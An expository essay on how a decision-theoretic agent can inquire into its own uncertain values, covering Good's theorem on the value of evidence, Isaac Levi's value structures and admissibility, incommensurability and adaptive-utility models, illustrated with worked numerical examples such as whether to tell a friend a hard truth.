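# Refining one's values or reweighting them: how a decision-theoretic agent can inquire into what it values

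## What it is to be uncertain about one's own values

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The standard theory assumes that the agent's values are settled, even if its beliefs about the world are uncertain. But real agents often lack settled values. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth may know what would follow either way and still be stuck, because she does not know how much honesty matters to her compared with kindness. *Value inquiry* is any activity by which an agent tries to settle what it values before it chooses, such as private reflection, a conversation, or a harder look at the options. This inquiry takes time, which raises the question of when it is worthwhile.

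### Acts, credences and utilities

An *act* is something the agent can do. A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. On this theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

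*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) quotes an everyday example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a successful trip is worth 10 to him, a rained-off trip −5 and a day at home 0, and that his credence in fine weather is 0.6. The trip's expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying at home, so he should go.

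The version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 derives an agent's utilities from preferences the agent already has. It starts with *states*, which are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control, and *outcomes*, which are what the agent ultimately cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts meet a few coherence conditions, then exactly one assignment of credences represents those preferences, together with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. An agent that has not yet decided what it prefers therefore has no such function to consult.

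That gap is easy to overlook because philosophers have often treated ends as beyond the reach of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces this view to David Hume, for whom reason finds the means to an agent's ends, and the ends themselves are simply facts about the agent's psychology. Expected utility theory fits this view but does not require it. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility presume a stable set of values, so they leave open when an agent should act on its present utility function and when it should work on that function first.

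### Telling a friend a hard truth

A small example shows most of what can happen. An agent can *Tell* a friend a hard truth or stay *Silent*. It cares about honesty and kindness. Each is a *value dimension*, a respect in which the agent scores its options. The *weight* of a value dimension is the number that sets how much it counts in the overall utility. Honesty has weight w, between 0 and 1, and kindness has weight 1 − w.

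| Act | Honesty | Kindness | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 8 | 2 | 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w |
| Silent | 3 | 7 | 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w |

At w = 0.5 both acts are worth 5. The value of Tell minus the value of Silent is 10w − 5, so Tell is better when w is above 0.5 and Silent is better when w is below it.

The example contains no uncertainty about facts. The agent knows how the friend will take the news and what silence will lead to; if it did not, each score would be an expectation over the possible outcomes. The example also makes two assumptions that many people would dispute. It scores honesty and kindness on a common scale, and it adds the scores together, so that a point of honesty counts the same however unkind the act is.

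The agent can score Tell and Silent at 5 each for two different reasons. It may be sure that honesty and kindness matter equally, in which case it is indifferent and can toss a coin without regret. Or it may have no idea whether honesty deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, and set w at 0.5 only because that is the midpoint. Silent wins by 2 points at 0.3 and Tell wins by 2 at 0.7, so tossing a coin would be rather careless. A single utility number for each act does not distinguish these two cases.

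### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

London and Mohseni call uncertainty about states of the world *epistemic* and uncertainty about the nature and scope of one's own values *axiological*. The photographer has the first kind and the agent with the hard truth has the second.

*Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, defines the second kind more exactly. A person is uncertain about her values at a given time if she has several and cannot decide how they rank or how much they differ in importance. In the table above, knowing the ranking is enough, because if honesty outweighs kindness, w is above 0.5 and the agent should Tell. But if the kindness score of Silent is raised from 7 to 9, the break-even weight rises to about 0.58, and an agent that is sure honesty comes first still cannot choose, because it does not know by how much.

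Hermerén and colleagues also describe a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The drug may help this patient, but using it adds to the resistance that will harm other patients later. The doctor may have no doubts about these consequences and still not know how to rank this patient's good against that of the later patients. More medical data would not help. This is clear evidence that doubt about values is separate from doubt about facts, although in practice the two usually occur together, and it is often hard to tell which is delaying a decision.

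Uncertainty about values can arise before any attempt to rank them. In a dispute over closing a nuclear power plant, the parties appeal to safety, trust and efficiency, all of which Hermerén and colleagues describe as vague terms. People who give efficiency the same weight may still disagree about the plant because they have different notions of efficiency. A single person can also be unsure which notion she holds.

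Value uncertainty differs from two related conditions. *Value instability* is change over time. An agent may be certain on Monday that w is 0.3 and equally certain on Friday that it is 0.7. *Moral uncertainty*, as Hermerén and colleagues use the phrase, is doubt about which ethical theory to apply, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of rights. Value uncertainty doesn't require such doubt, since someone who has never heard of either theory can be thoroughly unsure whether to tell her friend the truth.

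The American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey thought that people can be uncertain about what they value. He rejected the view that values are just tastes or desires, which people feel directly and can identify by looking inward. As Welchman (2010) reports his argument, this view implies that nobody can sincerely wonder what she values, that values are not open to rational criticism, and that people cannot strictly disagree about them, and all three implications conflict with what people actually do. A defender of the view could reply that apparent doubts about values are always really doubts about facts, such as how one will feel afterwards. This reply has some force in the case of the friend, but it looks weaker for the doctor, whose question is about what matters more and not about her future feelings.

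### Weakness of will

An agent can also fail to act well while knowing exactly what it values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour despite judging that, all things considered, it would be better to get back to a conference paper. Philosophers call this *weakness of will*, or akrasia. From the outside it can look just like value uncertainty, since in both cases the person dithers and does not do the obvious thing.

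Dewey and James Tufts distinguished temptation from sincere puzzlement about right and wrong in the 1932 revision of their textbook *Ethics*. Steven Fesmire retells their cases in *Ethics reconstructed*, a chapter of a book on Dewey. In one case, a bank employee is tempted to embezzle money. His pulse may race, but he has little to reflect on because he is not sincerely puzzled about right and wrong. In the other, a citizen has grown up loyal to her country, but it has gone to war and her religious convictions set her against the war. She has to choose "between competing moral loyalties and convictions", and she cannot do so without thinking.

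On London and Mohseni's reading, Dewey and Tufts held that the struggling agent needs strength of will, while the uncertain agent needs reflection and clarification. In the table, an agent that has settled on w = 0.8 values Tell at 6.8 and Silent at 3.8. If it stays silent because it dreads the conversation, it needs some courage, and learning more about its values won't help. An agent with no settled w can't use courage in the same way, because it has no verdict to carry out.

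It is harder in real life than in a textbook to tell whether an agent is uncertain about its values, and the agent making that judgment has an interest in the answer. Someone who dreads a conversation may find it convenient to decide that she is not sure how much honesty matters. Fesmire (2018), in *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism*, grants on Dewey's behalf that deliberation can lead people into temptation by supplying rationalisations, and that in some simple cases it is best to follow a good habit. Dewey nevertheless thought that moral uncertainty is often a sign of conscientiousness. Both points seem right, so an agent's report that it is unsure is by itself weak evidence that it needs to inquire.

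Dewey would probably have objected to the table as well. In a 1930 lecture in Paris, he argued that moral life has at least three independent factors, which he matched to the concepts of the good, duty and virtue, and that none of them reduces to another. If he was right, some conflicts may have no correct w for the agent to find. London and Mohseni, who draw partly on the philosopher Isaac Levi, list several reasons why an agent might lack a single trade-off between its values. One is that the agent has not had time to work one out. Two others would remain however much time it had. No unique trade-off may exist, or the agent may hold an ethical view that forbids making one, as Kantians do when they deny that a person's dignity has a price.

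### What an inquiry might deliver

Suppose the agent puts off the decision about its friend and thinks. It might then do one of four things. *Reweighting* changes or narrows w and leaves honesty, kindness and the two acts as they were. *Specifying* makes a value more specific. For example, the agent might decide that honesty means leaving no false impression, and the same two acts may score differently on that. *Altering* replaces a value with something that is not a more determinate version of it, such as replacing honesty with loyalty. *Option refinement*, which London and Mohseni call value refinement, splits Tell into more detailed acts, such as telling the friend bluntly and telling the friend gently, and values each.

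### Good's theorem on free evidence

Decision theorists have long had a clear answer to when inquiry into facts is worthwhile. It grew out of a puzzle about betting that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. He imagined someone about to bet on a horse, Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the news that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that news and much other evidence. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer's puzzle was why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

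The British statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967, in a three-page note. He proved that if evidence costs nothing, the expected utility of looking at it before choosing is never lower than that of choosing straight away. Torsell lists three precursors: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a proof in Savage's 1954 book, and closely related arguments about repeated bets in Hosiasson's 1931 paper, which contains the photographer example.

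The proof takes two lines. Let A₁, A₂, … be the acts, and let E₁, E₂, … be the possible results of the observation, exactly one of which will occur. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of Aⱼ once the agent has learned Eₖ.

Choose now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Learn first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the possible results, while an agent that learns the result first can pick the best act for each. Whatever the result, the best act for it is at least as good as the act the agent would have picked in advance, so learning first is also at least as good on average. Schwarz summarizes the argument in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by noting that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

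The two lines are equal when one act is best whatever the observation shows. In the photographer example, the utilities above imply that he should travel as long as his credence in fine weather is more than one third. Suppose he can consult one of three free forecasts, which differ in quality, before deciding. Each of the first two is equally likely to bring good news or bad, while the third, which is perfect, brings good news with probability 0.6.

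| Forecast | Credence in fine weather after good or bad news | What he then does | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Travels | 4 | – |
| Rough | 0.75 or 0.45 | Travels either way | 4 | 0 |
| Good | 0.9 or 0.3 | Travels, or stays at home | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0 | Travels, or stays at home | 6 | 2 |

The rough forecast gives him evidence that changes his credence a good deal, and after bad news he expects only 1.75 from setting out instead of 4. But he still sets out, so he gains nothing in expectation from having looked. The good forecast is worth 0.25 in expectation, because half the time he hears bad news and stays home, where he gets 0 instead of an expected −0.5.

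Several conditions have to hold. The observation must take no time or money. The agent must expect to revise its credences by the standard rule, *conditionalisation* (adopting the credences it already had on the supposition of what it learns), and then to maximise expected utility. Its acts must not alter the probabilities of the states (*act-state independence*). London and Mohseni also require the agent's initial credences to be proper and countably additive, which matters only when there are infinitely many possibilities. They cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that information can leave people worse off once others respond to it.

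Schwarz thinks even the usual list of conditions is too short. In one counterexample, adapted from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. She can find out for free who the villain is. If she does, the novel will be spoiled, whoever the villain is, and she will read the biography instead, so she rightly declines. Good's proof assumes that an observation affects the agent only through what it reveals about the world, but here learning the answer itself reduces her enjoyment of the novel.

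A stranger case from Schwarz involves a reliable predictor and two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it would not look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent starts out 50% confident in each prediction. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, from which it expects $1. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted this and take the black box, which by its present credences is worth only 50 cents. So on causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they would bring about, it should not look. One can defend Good by saying that such cases violate the spirit of his assumptions, but anyone who does so concedes that free evidence is only safe when getting it changes nothing else. Such cases hardly matter for the photographer,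 since reading a forecast neither changes the weather nor spoils the pictures.

Good's proof uses the same utilities throughout, but an agent that thinks about honesty may end up with different ones. One fairly direct way to apply the theorem is to treat w as an unknown fact, assign credences to its possible values, and count reflection as evidence about it. Good's argument then applies unchanged, provided his other conditions hold and the agent can list the candidate values in advance. An agent that comes to understand honesty in a new way, or notices a gentler way of telling the truth that had not occurred to it, had no such list. London and Mohseni supply a separate theorem for finer options. When inquiry changes the utility function itself, "expected gain" is ambiguous, because the agent could measure the gain by its original values or its new ones.

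## Reweighting: inquiry as a search for the right weights

Reweighting mostly avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't change the scores for honesty and kindness. An agent that can put a credence on each candidate weight can therefore work out in advance what an answer would be worth.

### What learning the weight is worth

Suppose the agent thinks the right weight for honesty is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If it chooses now, it expects 5 from either act. If it learns the weight first, it will stay silent if the weight is 0.3, which is worth 5.8, and tell if the weight is 0.7, which is worth 6.2. The average is 6, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 1 point for an inquiry that is sure to find the weight.

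The distance between the candidate weights matters less than whether they lie on opposite sides of the break-even weight. If the candidates are 0.1 and 0.9, learning the right one is worth 2 points. If they are 0.55 and 0.95, the agent gains nothing by learning the right one, because it would tell the truth either way. Those two weights are as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7, which do lie on opposite sides.

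Inquiry rarely reveals the right weight with certainty. Suppose the agent can consult a sensible relative, whose advice points to the right weight three times in four. Afterwards, its expected weight will be either 0.6, in which case it will tell, with an expected value of 5.6 points, or 0.4, in which case it will stay silent, with an expected value of 5.4. The talk is worth half a point.

These figures drop if a decent compromise is available. Suppose the agent could also give a *Hint*, which scores 6 on honesty and 5 on kindness and so is worth 5 + w. Without any inquiry, the agent now expects 5.5 instead of 5. Learning the weight still brings it to 6, so the gain is only half a point. The talk with the relative is now worth nothing, because Hint ties with Tell if the expected weight comes out at 0.6 and with Silent if it comes out at 0.4, so the agent could choose Hint regardless of what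 the relative advises.

### Levi's value structures

All of this requires the agent to have a credence for each candidate weight. Isaac Levi thought that an agent whose values really conflict may have no such credences. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argued that agents often must choose before they have balanced their values against each other, and that such a choice can be rational without being optimal.

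Levi started from *value commitments*, which are constraints on how an agent may evaluate its options. Moral principles, professional obligations, political loyalties and aesthetic ideals can all be value commitments. In the chapter *Value Structures*, Levi imagines that Jones owes Smith money and can repay in cash, repay by cheque or not repay at all. If Jones is committed to repaying his debts, he must rank both cash and cheque above not repaying. The commitment leaves him free to rank cash and cheque in any way he likes, and does not imply that they are equally good.

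An agent's commitments usually leave several evaluations open in this way. Levi calls the set of all evaluations that the commitments together permit the agent's *value structure*. An option is *admissible* if it is best on at least one of these evaluations, and *Choice and Foreknowledge*, another chapter of the book, says that a rational agent should choose only admissible options. Suppose the commitments of the agent with the hard truth permit any honesty weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Silent is best at 0.3 and Tell is best at 0.7, so both are admissible and the agent may do either.

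Levi also required that if a value structure permits two evaluations, it permits every weighted average of them. This makes no difference when the only options are Tell and Silent, but it matters once there is a third option. The table below adds Hint and a *Clumsy hint*, which is one point worse than Hint on both values.

| Act | Honesty | Kindness | Overall at w = 0.3 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.7 |
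|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Silent | 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Hint | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Clumsy hint | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

If 0.3 and 0.7 were the only permissible weights, Hint would be inadmissible, since it is best at neither. Closure makes the weights between them permissible too, so Hint is admissible, since it is best from 0.4 to 0.6.

In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) defends closure under weighted averages with the example of two allies in the Iraq war. George ranks staying the course above a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal above cutting and running. Tony has the opposite ranking. They agree about how good each outcome would be and disagree about the probabilities, but Levi holds that value structures should be closed under averages too. One of his arguments is that any permissible evaluation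 should respect whatever George and Tony agree on, including their agreements about lotteries over the options, and weighted averages of their evaluations always do. Another is that excluding the averages means closing one's mind to them before any inquiry has begun.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish disputed this by proving that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no true mixture of their positions preserves everything they agree on. Levi answered by averaging the probabilities and the utilities separately, though he admitted this would not settle the matter for everyone. The objection doesn't apply to the agent with the hard truth, who has no doubts about the facts.

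### When a compromise is worth considering

A compromise that comes second on both values may or may not be admissible. Levi's test first rescales each value so that the best of the three options scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Levi calls the compromise *second worst* if it scores below 0.5 on both values, which puts it nearer the worst option than the best, and *second best* if it scores at least 0.5 on both. Hint is second best because it rescales to 0.6 on each value, and a Clumsy hint is second worst because it rescales to 0.4 on each.

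A Clumsy hint is worth 4 + w. Silent beats it at every weight below 0.6 and Tell beats it at every weight above 0.4, so it is never the best option. Tossing a coin between Tell and Silent gives an average of 5.5 for honesty and 4.5 for kindness, half a point more on each than the hint.

Being second worst is sufficient for a compromise to be inadmissible but not quite necessary, although Levi describes it as both. A compromise that scores 4 for honesty and 5.5 for kindness rescales to 0.2 and 0.7, so it is not second worst, yet no weight puts it on top. A compromise is admissible exactly when its two rescaled scores add up to at least 1.

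The economist Amartya Sen proposed a more permissive rule, which lets an agent choose any *maximal* option, meaning one for which no other option is strictly better. A Clumsy hint qualifies because neither Tell nor Silent is better at every weight. The hint is better than Tell at weights below 0.4 and better than Silent at weights above 0.6. Levi thought that a rule this weak abandons standards of rational choice, and the coin toss suggests he was right. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), the essay that won the Isaac Levi Prize, also rejects Sen's rule for incomplete rankings. It leaves open whether Levi's rule is any better, because that rule needs numerical scores and averages, while the essay works only with rankings.

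This reliance on numbers is a drawback. When either Hint or Clumsy hint is the only compromise between Tell and Silent, it ranks second on honesty and second on kindness. An agent that knows only how its options rank on each value therefore cannot tell which kind of compromise it faces.

Levi's rule also has the odd result that the agent may choose a Clumsy hint when the only alternative is Tell, or when the only alternative is Silent, but not when both are available. No single ranking of the three acts could produce this pattern, since an option ranked at least as high as each of the others could still be chosen when both are available. Levi accepts the result and concludes that what an agent may do depends heavily on what else it could do. This illustrates London and Mohseni's point that choices that are rational by Levi's standard need not correspond to any utility function.

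If the test removes only Clumsy hint, Tell, Silent and Hint are all admissible. The agent can then turn to *second-order values*, which it applies only to the admissible options. If several options remain, it can repeat the step with further values. For instance, it might prefer acts it can take back, which would favour Silent because it can still tell the truth tomorrow. An agent that stays silent for this reason has acted without deciding whether kindness matters more than honesty.

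### Can an agent have credences about weights?

Levi had a reason to reject the calculation that put the worth of learning the weight at 1 point. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to 0.3 and 0.7. Its expected weight is then 0.5, and it evaluates every act exactly as an agent certain of 0.5 would. It was supposed to be undecided between 0.3 and 0.7, but it ends up committed to a weight it thinks is wrong. Olsson (2006) sets out Levi's version of this argument for probabilities in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. Levi inferred that probability judgments are neither true nor false, and he extended this conclusion to value judgments. If he is right, there is no correct weight for the agent to have credences about, and it can only hold several weights to be permissible at once.

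A fairly good reply is that an agent could act on a weight of 0.5 without believing that 0.5 is right, just as someone who is certain that a coin is biased, but has no idea which way, can bet on it at even odds without believing that it is fair. But the reply depends on there being a correct weight, as there is a fact about the coin's bias, and Levi denies that there is one. So the 1-point figure is sound for an agent that believes it is looking for a weight that already exists. An agent that agrees with Levi can still work out that it would lose 2 points by choosing wrongly at either end of its range, but it has no way to average those losses.

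### Hard choices that are not ties

An agent that faces an exact tie can pick either option. Levi (2004) makes this point in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict* with the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good options. Many hard choices don't seem to be exact ties, and the *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they aren't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents the argument through an example from Joseph Raz. A person could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. A slightly improved legal career, with a bit more pay for example, is better than the original legal career. If the two original careers were equal in value, the improved legal career would also be better than the musical one. But it does not seem to be, so the original careers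 are not equal. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three standard relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them.

The same argument applies to the friend case. Suppose the agent finds that telling would be slightly more honest than it had thought, and raises Tell's honesty score from 8 to 8.2. An agent with a settled weight of 0.5 should now tell, because Tell is worth 5.1 and Silent 5. An agent that permits any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 still finds Silent best at every weight below about 0.49, so both acts remain admissible. Silent would still be admissible even if the agent raised both of Tell's scores by 2 points. A set of weights can therefore represent a choice that a small improvement doesn't settle, which a single utility number can't do.

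Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Donald Regan thinks one of the three relations always holds. Critics who share his view point out that comparing whole careers is complicated, so people may be wrong when they judge that neither is better. John Broome thinks the case is vague, so it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Derek Parfit called such options roughly equal. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, thinks they can stand in a fourth relation, being *on a par*. In later work, she holds that an agent's own commitments help settle such choices.

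Regan's side has a strong point here. An agent that is convinced a correct weight exists but has not found it will also refuse to say that the improved Tell is better than Silent, because for all it knows the correct weight is 0.3. Its refusal shows only that it does not think it faces a tie. The argument can't settle whether the agent is ignorant of the correct weight or there is no correct weight to know.

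### Why a conflict may stay unresolved

Levi's two sources of unresolved conflict, too little time and the lack of a unique trade-off, have different consequences for inquiry. If the agent is only short of time, there is a unique trade-off to find, and the agent can use the earlier calculations to decide how much effort to put into the search. It should keep thinking while it can, and fall back on admissibility and second-order values at the deadline.

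If there is no unique trade-off, thinking won't produce one, but it may still help the agent decide what to do. Suppose the agent comes to see that no weight below 0.55 is defensible, but cannot narrow the range any further. Of its two original acts, only Tell is still admissible, so it has settled what to do without finding a single value for w.

Values are *incommensurable*, in the broad sense, when no common measure ranks them. In one version, described by David Wiggins, values have no general rate of exchange across all situations, though there can still be a right answer in each one. Hermerén and colleagues give an example that fits this description. Someone thinking about abortion may put a woman's right to decide for herself above justice, but when asked whether to spend scarce health funds on uterus transplants or on malaria, may put justice above the right of those affected to decide.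 No single weight covers both cases, but this person can still reach an answer in each. A more radical claim is that some conflicts have no true ranking at all, even for the case at hand. Only this would leave the agent with no answer to find about its friend. The difficulty grows if the agent is also unsure what its acts will lead to. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, proves that when outcomes may be incommensurable, no theory of choice under uncertainty can meet all of a handful of conditions that each look plausible.

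During an inquiry, an agent usually can't tell whether it needs more time or has no trade-off to find, because both feel like being unable to decide. Levi was wary of giving up too soon. Olsson quotes him as writing that to insist in advance on a choice between incommensurables is to "place roadblocks in the path of inquiry", an image he took from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The remark comes from a discussion of rival scientific theories, but it seems just as sensible about values, since one failed attempt to weigh honesty against kindness is poor evidence that nobody could do it.

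London and Mohseni add a different kind of source to Levi's two, the Kantian objection to putting a price on dignity. An agent that holds this view may be able to name a rate of exchange, but its ethics forbids it to do so. It therefore does something wrong when it searches for w, even if the search succeeds.

It can still rank some options. James Griffin used *trumping* for a relation in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. A Kantian can let dignity trump comfort without asking how much comfort dignity is worth. But trumping doesn't help an agent that must choose between the dignity of two people. Levi's framework doesn't easily avoid exchange rates either, since closure under averages makes every intermediate rate permissible. Suppose the agent rejects closure and allows only two evaluations, one by honesty alone and one by kindness alone. Hint is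 then inadmissible, because it is best on neither. It would be strange if respect for both values ruled out an act that does fairly well on both. So the objection to setting exchange rates for certain values is serious, but it doesn't provide an alternative to weighing them.

### What no weight can change

Finding the right weights does not change how an option scores on each value, so Tell still has 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness. An agent that learns that w is exactly 0.7 will tell the truth, and will still be 5 points less kind than if it had kept quiet. Some philosophers regard this kind of loss as central to moral life. *Moral Conflict Resolution and Normative Adjustment* (Bina 2024) describes Bernard Williams's view that the remorse people feel after a hard choice is a sign that the duty they did not fulfil still matters. Even someone who rejects Williams's wider doubts about resolving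 moral conflict by reflection can accept that the right weight settles what to do but does not make up for the lost kindness.

An act that scored 8 for honesty and 7 for kindness would be best at every weight, so the agent could choose it without knowing w. To find such an act, the agent has to look again at its options, because thinking about weights won't reveal one. London and Mohseni have a theorem on when looking again can remove a dilemma.

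Reweighting also takes for granted how the agent describes the possible consequences. In *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, Levi (1999) answers Leeds, a critic who had pointed out that the verdicts of Levi's criterion depend on how one divides up those consequences. Levi replies that he and his critics differ over how far belief and value can be separated. Whoever is right, finding the weights may not be enough, because two agents with the same weights may reach different verdicts if they describe the consequences differently.

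### Did Levi think values were fixed?

London and Mohseni say that Levi models inquiry into values as "identifying relative weights among fixed values", while they show that inquiry can alter the values themselves. Their description fits Levi's rule for choosing, which takes a set of commitments and a set of options as given and determines which options are admissible, but it is much less accurate about what he thought inquiry was for.

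In *Moral Struggle* (1986), the opening chapter of *Hard Choices*, Levi writes that our knowledge of good and evil is fragmentary and, like science, "open to revision and improvement". He rejects the idea that people already know what is good and lack only the willpower to do it. The last chapter, *Conflict and Inquiry* (1986), discusses Dewey, whose "habits" Levi says correspond roughly to his own value commitments. Commitments that have worked well together can, often unexpectedly, stop being jointly applicable, and the conflict then prompts an inquiry aimed at revising them. Much of that chapter reports Dewey's view, so on its own it would be weak evidence of Levi's, but Levi makes the same point in his own voice in the opening chapter.

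Revising a commitment can go well beyond reweighting. If Jones gives up his commitment to repaying debts, he can rank not repaying at the top, which no permissible evaluation did before. If he adds a commitment to keeping a record of his payments, he can no longer rank cash above cheque. Giving up a commitment generally enlarges the set of permissible evaluations, and adding one generally shrinks it. An agent that took on a commitment to loyalty could end up with evaluations that no weighting of honesty and kindness would produce.

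Levi takes a similar view in his 1992 article in the journal *Ethics*, also called "Conflict and Inquiry". In the passages that Bina quotes, he disagrees with Williams, who thought that trying to resolve conflicts between value commitments wrongly treats practical reasoning as theoretical. Levi replies that it is incoherent to judge that, all things considered, one ought to do something and also ought to refrain from it. An agent whose commitments imply both judgments therefore can't keep them all unchanged. Bina takes Levi to hold that moral inquiry works much like other inquiry, with people adjusting their commitments as they solve problems.

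Levi's 2006 paper describes how two people who disagree can begin such an inquiry. They retreat, at least for the sake of argument, to the views they share and suspend judgment on the rest. They then inquire in the hope of reaching a new agreement, which would add to those shared views. For a single agent torn between two commitments, the equivalent would be to stop insisting on either, treat both evaluations as permissible, and see whether further inquiry supports one of them or something new.

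So Levi does allow agents to give up and add value commitments, and London and Mohseni's description fits his decision rule better than it fits his philosophy. They have a stronger case when they say that decision theory had no counterpart to Good's theorem for uncertainty about values. Levi explained why an agent in conflict might revise its commitments, but his rule for choosing among options does not specify when the agent can expect to gain by revising them.

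## Preference learning: one's values as an unknown parameter

Unlike Levi, many economists, philosophers and computer scientists use models in which an agent already has a correct utility function but does not know what it is. In *preference learning*, the agent or an observer infers this function from evidence, within a set of candidates fixed in advance.

In all these models, the agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and a credence in each. When it gets evidence, such as an experience, an argument or a record of past choices, it updates its credences by Bayes' theorem. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, averaging over the candidates. The agent that asked a sensible relative about honesty followed these steps with only two candidates, the weights 0.3 and 0.7.

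### Good's theorem with an unknown utility function

Let θ be a candidate utility function, P(θ) the agent's credence that θ is the right one, and u(A, θ) the value of act A if θ is right. When the agent learns evidence e, it updates its credence from P(θ) to P(θ | e).

Choose now: max_A Σ_θ P(θ) · u(A, θ)

Learn first: Σ_e P(e) · max_A Σ_θ P(θ | e) · u(A, θ)

These are Good's two lines with candidate utility functions in place of states of the world, and his proof applies to them unchanged. If the agent is also unsure about facts, it can pair each state of the world with each candidate utility function, and the proof still works.

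Two of the conditions are harder to meet for values than for the weather. The evidence has to reveal θ without changing it, so the theorem does not cover a conversation that makes the agent care more about honesty. The agent's list of candidates for θ also has to include the right one. Bayesian updating never raises a credence of zero, so an agent that considers only weights for honesty and kindness will never conclude that loyalty was what mattered.

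Houlding (2008) shows in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* that an agent's uncertainty about its preferences can raise or lower the expected value of information about the world, but never makes it negative. Suppose one of two closed boxes holds an apple and the other a banana, and the agent gets a utility of 1 from the fruit it prefers and 0 from the other. Learning which box holds which fruit is worth 0.5 to an agent that knows its own taste, and nothing to one that thinks either taste equally likely. In another of Houlding's examples, information that is worthless to an agent certain it likes both outcomes equally becomes valuable as the agent starts to doubt this.

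### Adaptive utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed an early model of this kind in the 1970s. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory gives an agent a way to revise its probabilities when it gets new information, but no way to revise its utilities. In their model, the agent compares the utility it expected from an outcome with the utility it got, and any difference is evidence about its true utility function.

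One step of this works as follows. Suppose the agent with the hard truth first faces a smaller case with a colleague, in which telling and staying silent have the same scores as before. With equal credence in the weights 0.3 and 0.7, it expects 5 from telling. The true worth is 3.8 if the weight is 0.3 and 6.2 if it is 0.7. The agent tells the colleague, and can't put a number on how well it went, but it can sense whether it went better or worse than expected, and this impression is right four times in five. It seems to have gone better. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in 0.7 rises to

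(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The expected weight of honesty is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Telling the friend is worth 5.72 and staying silent is worth 4.52, so the agent should tell. In this model, the agent has changed only its beliefs about its values, not the values themselves.

Learning from how one's choices feel is a natural way to find out whether one likes bananas. It is less convincing as a way to find out how much one values honesty, because someone can feel wretched after telling the truth and still think, on reflection, that honesty mattered more. An agent that learns this way has to assume that its feelings track its values.

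The model differs most from the standard theory when the agent makes a series of choices. Houlding gives the example of someone who has often eaten apples but has never tried a banana. An apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana is worth either 0 or 2, which she will learn from one bite. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is worth 0, a banana has an expected worth of only 0.4, so for a single lunch she should have the apple. Over five lunches, however, apples alone give her 5, while starting with a banana and then sticking to whichever fruit turns out better gives an expected 5.2. If p is the probability that she dislikes bananas, trying one first is better when she has more than p/(1 − p) lunches ahead of her, which here means more than four. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment that yields information.

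Cyert and DeGroot also hoped, more boldly, that the theory would help explain the Allais paradox, in which people make a set of choices between lotteries that no fixed utility function can fit. Houlding doubts this because people would have to learn something about their tastes merely from being offered a lottery. That objection seems right, since people in the paradox don't experience any new outcome between choices.

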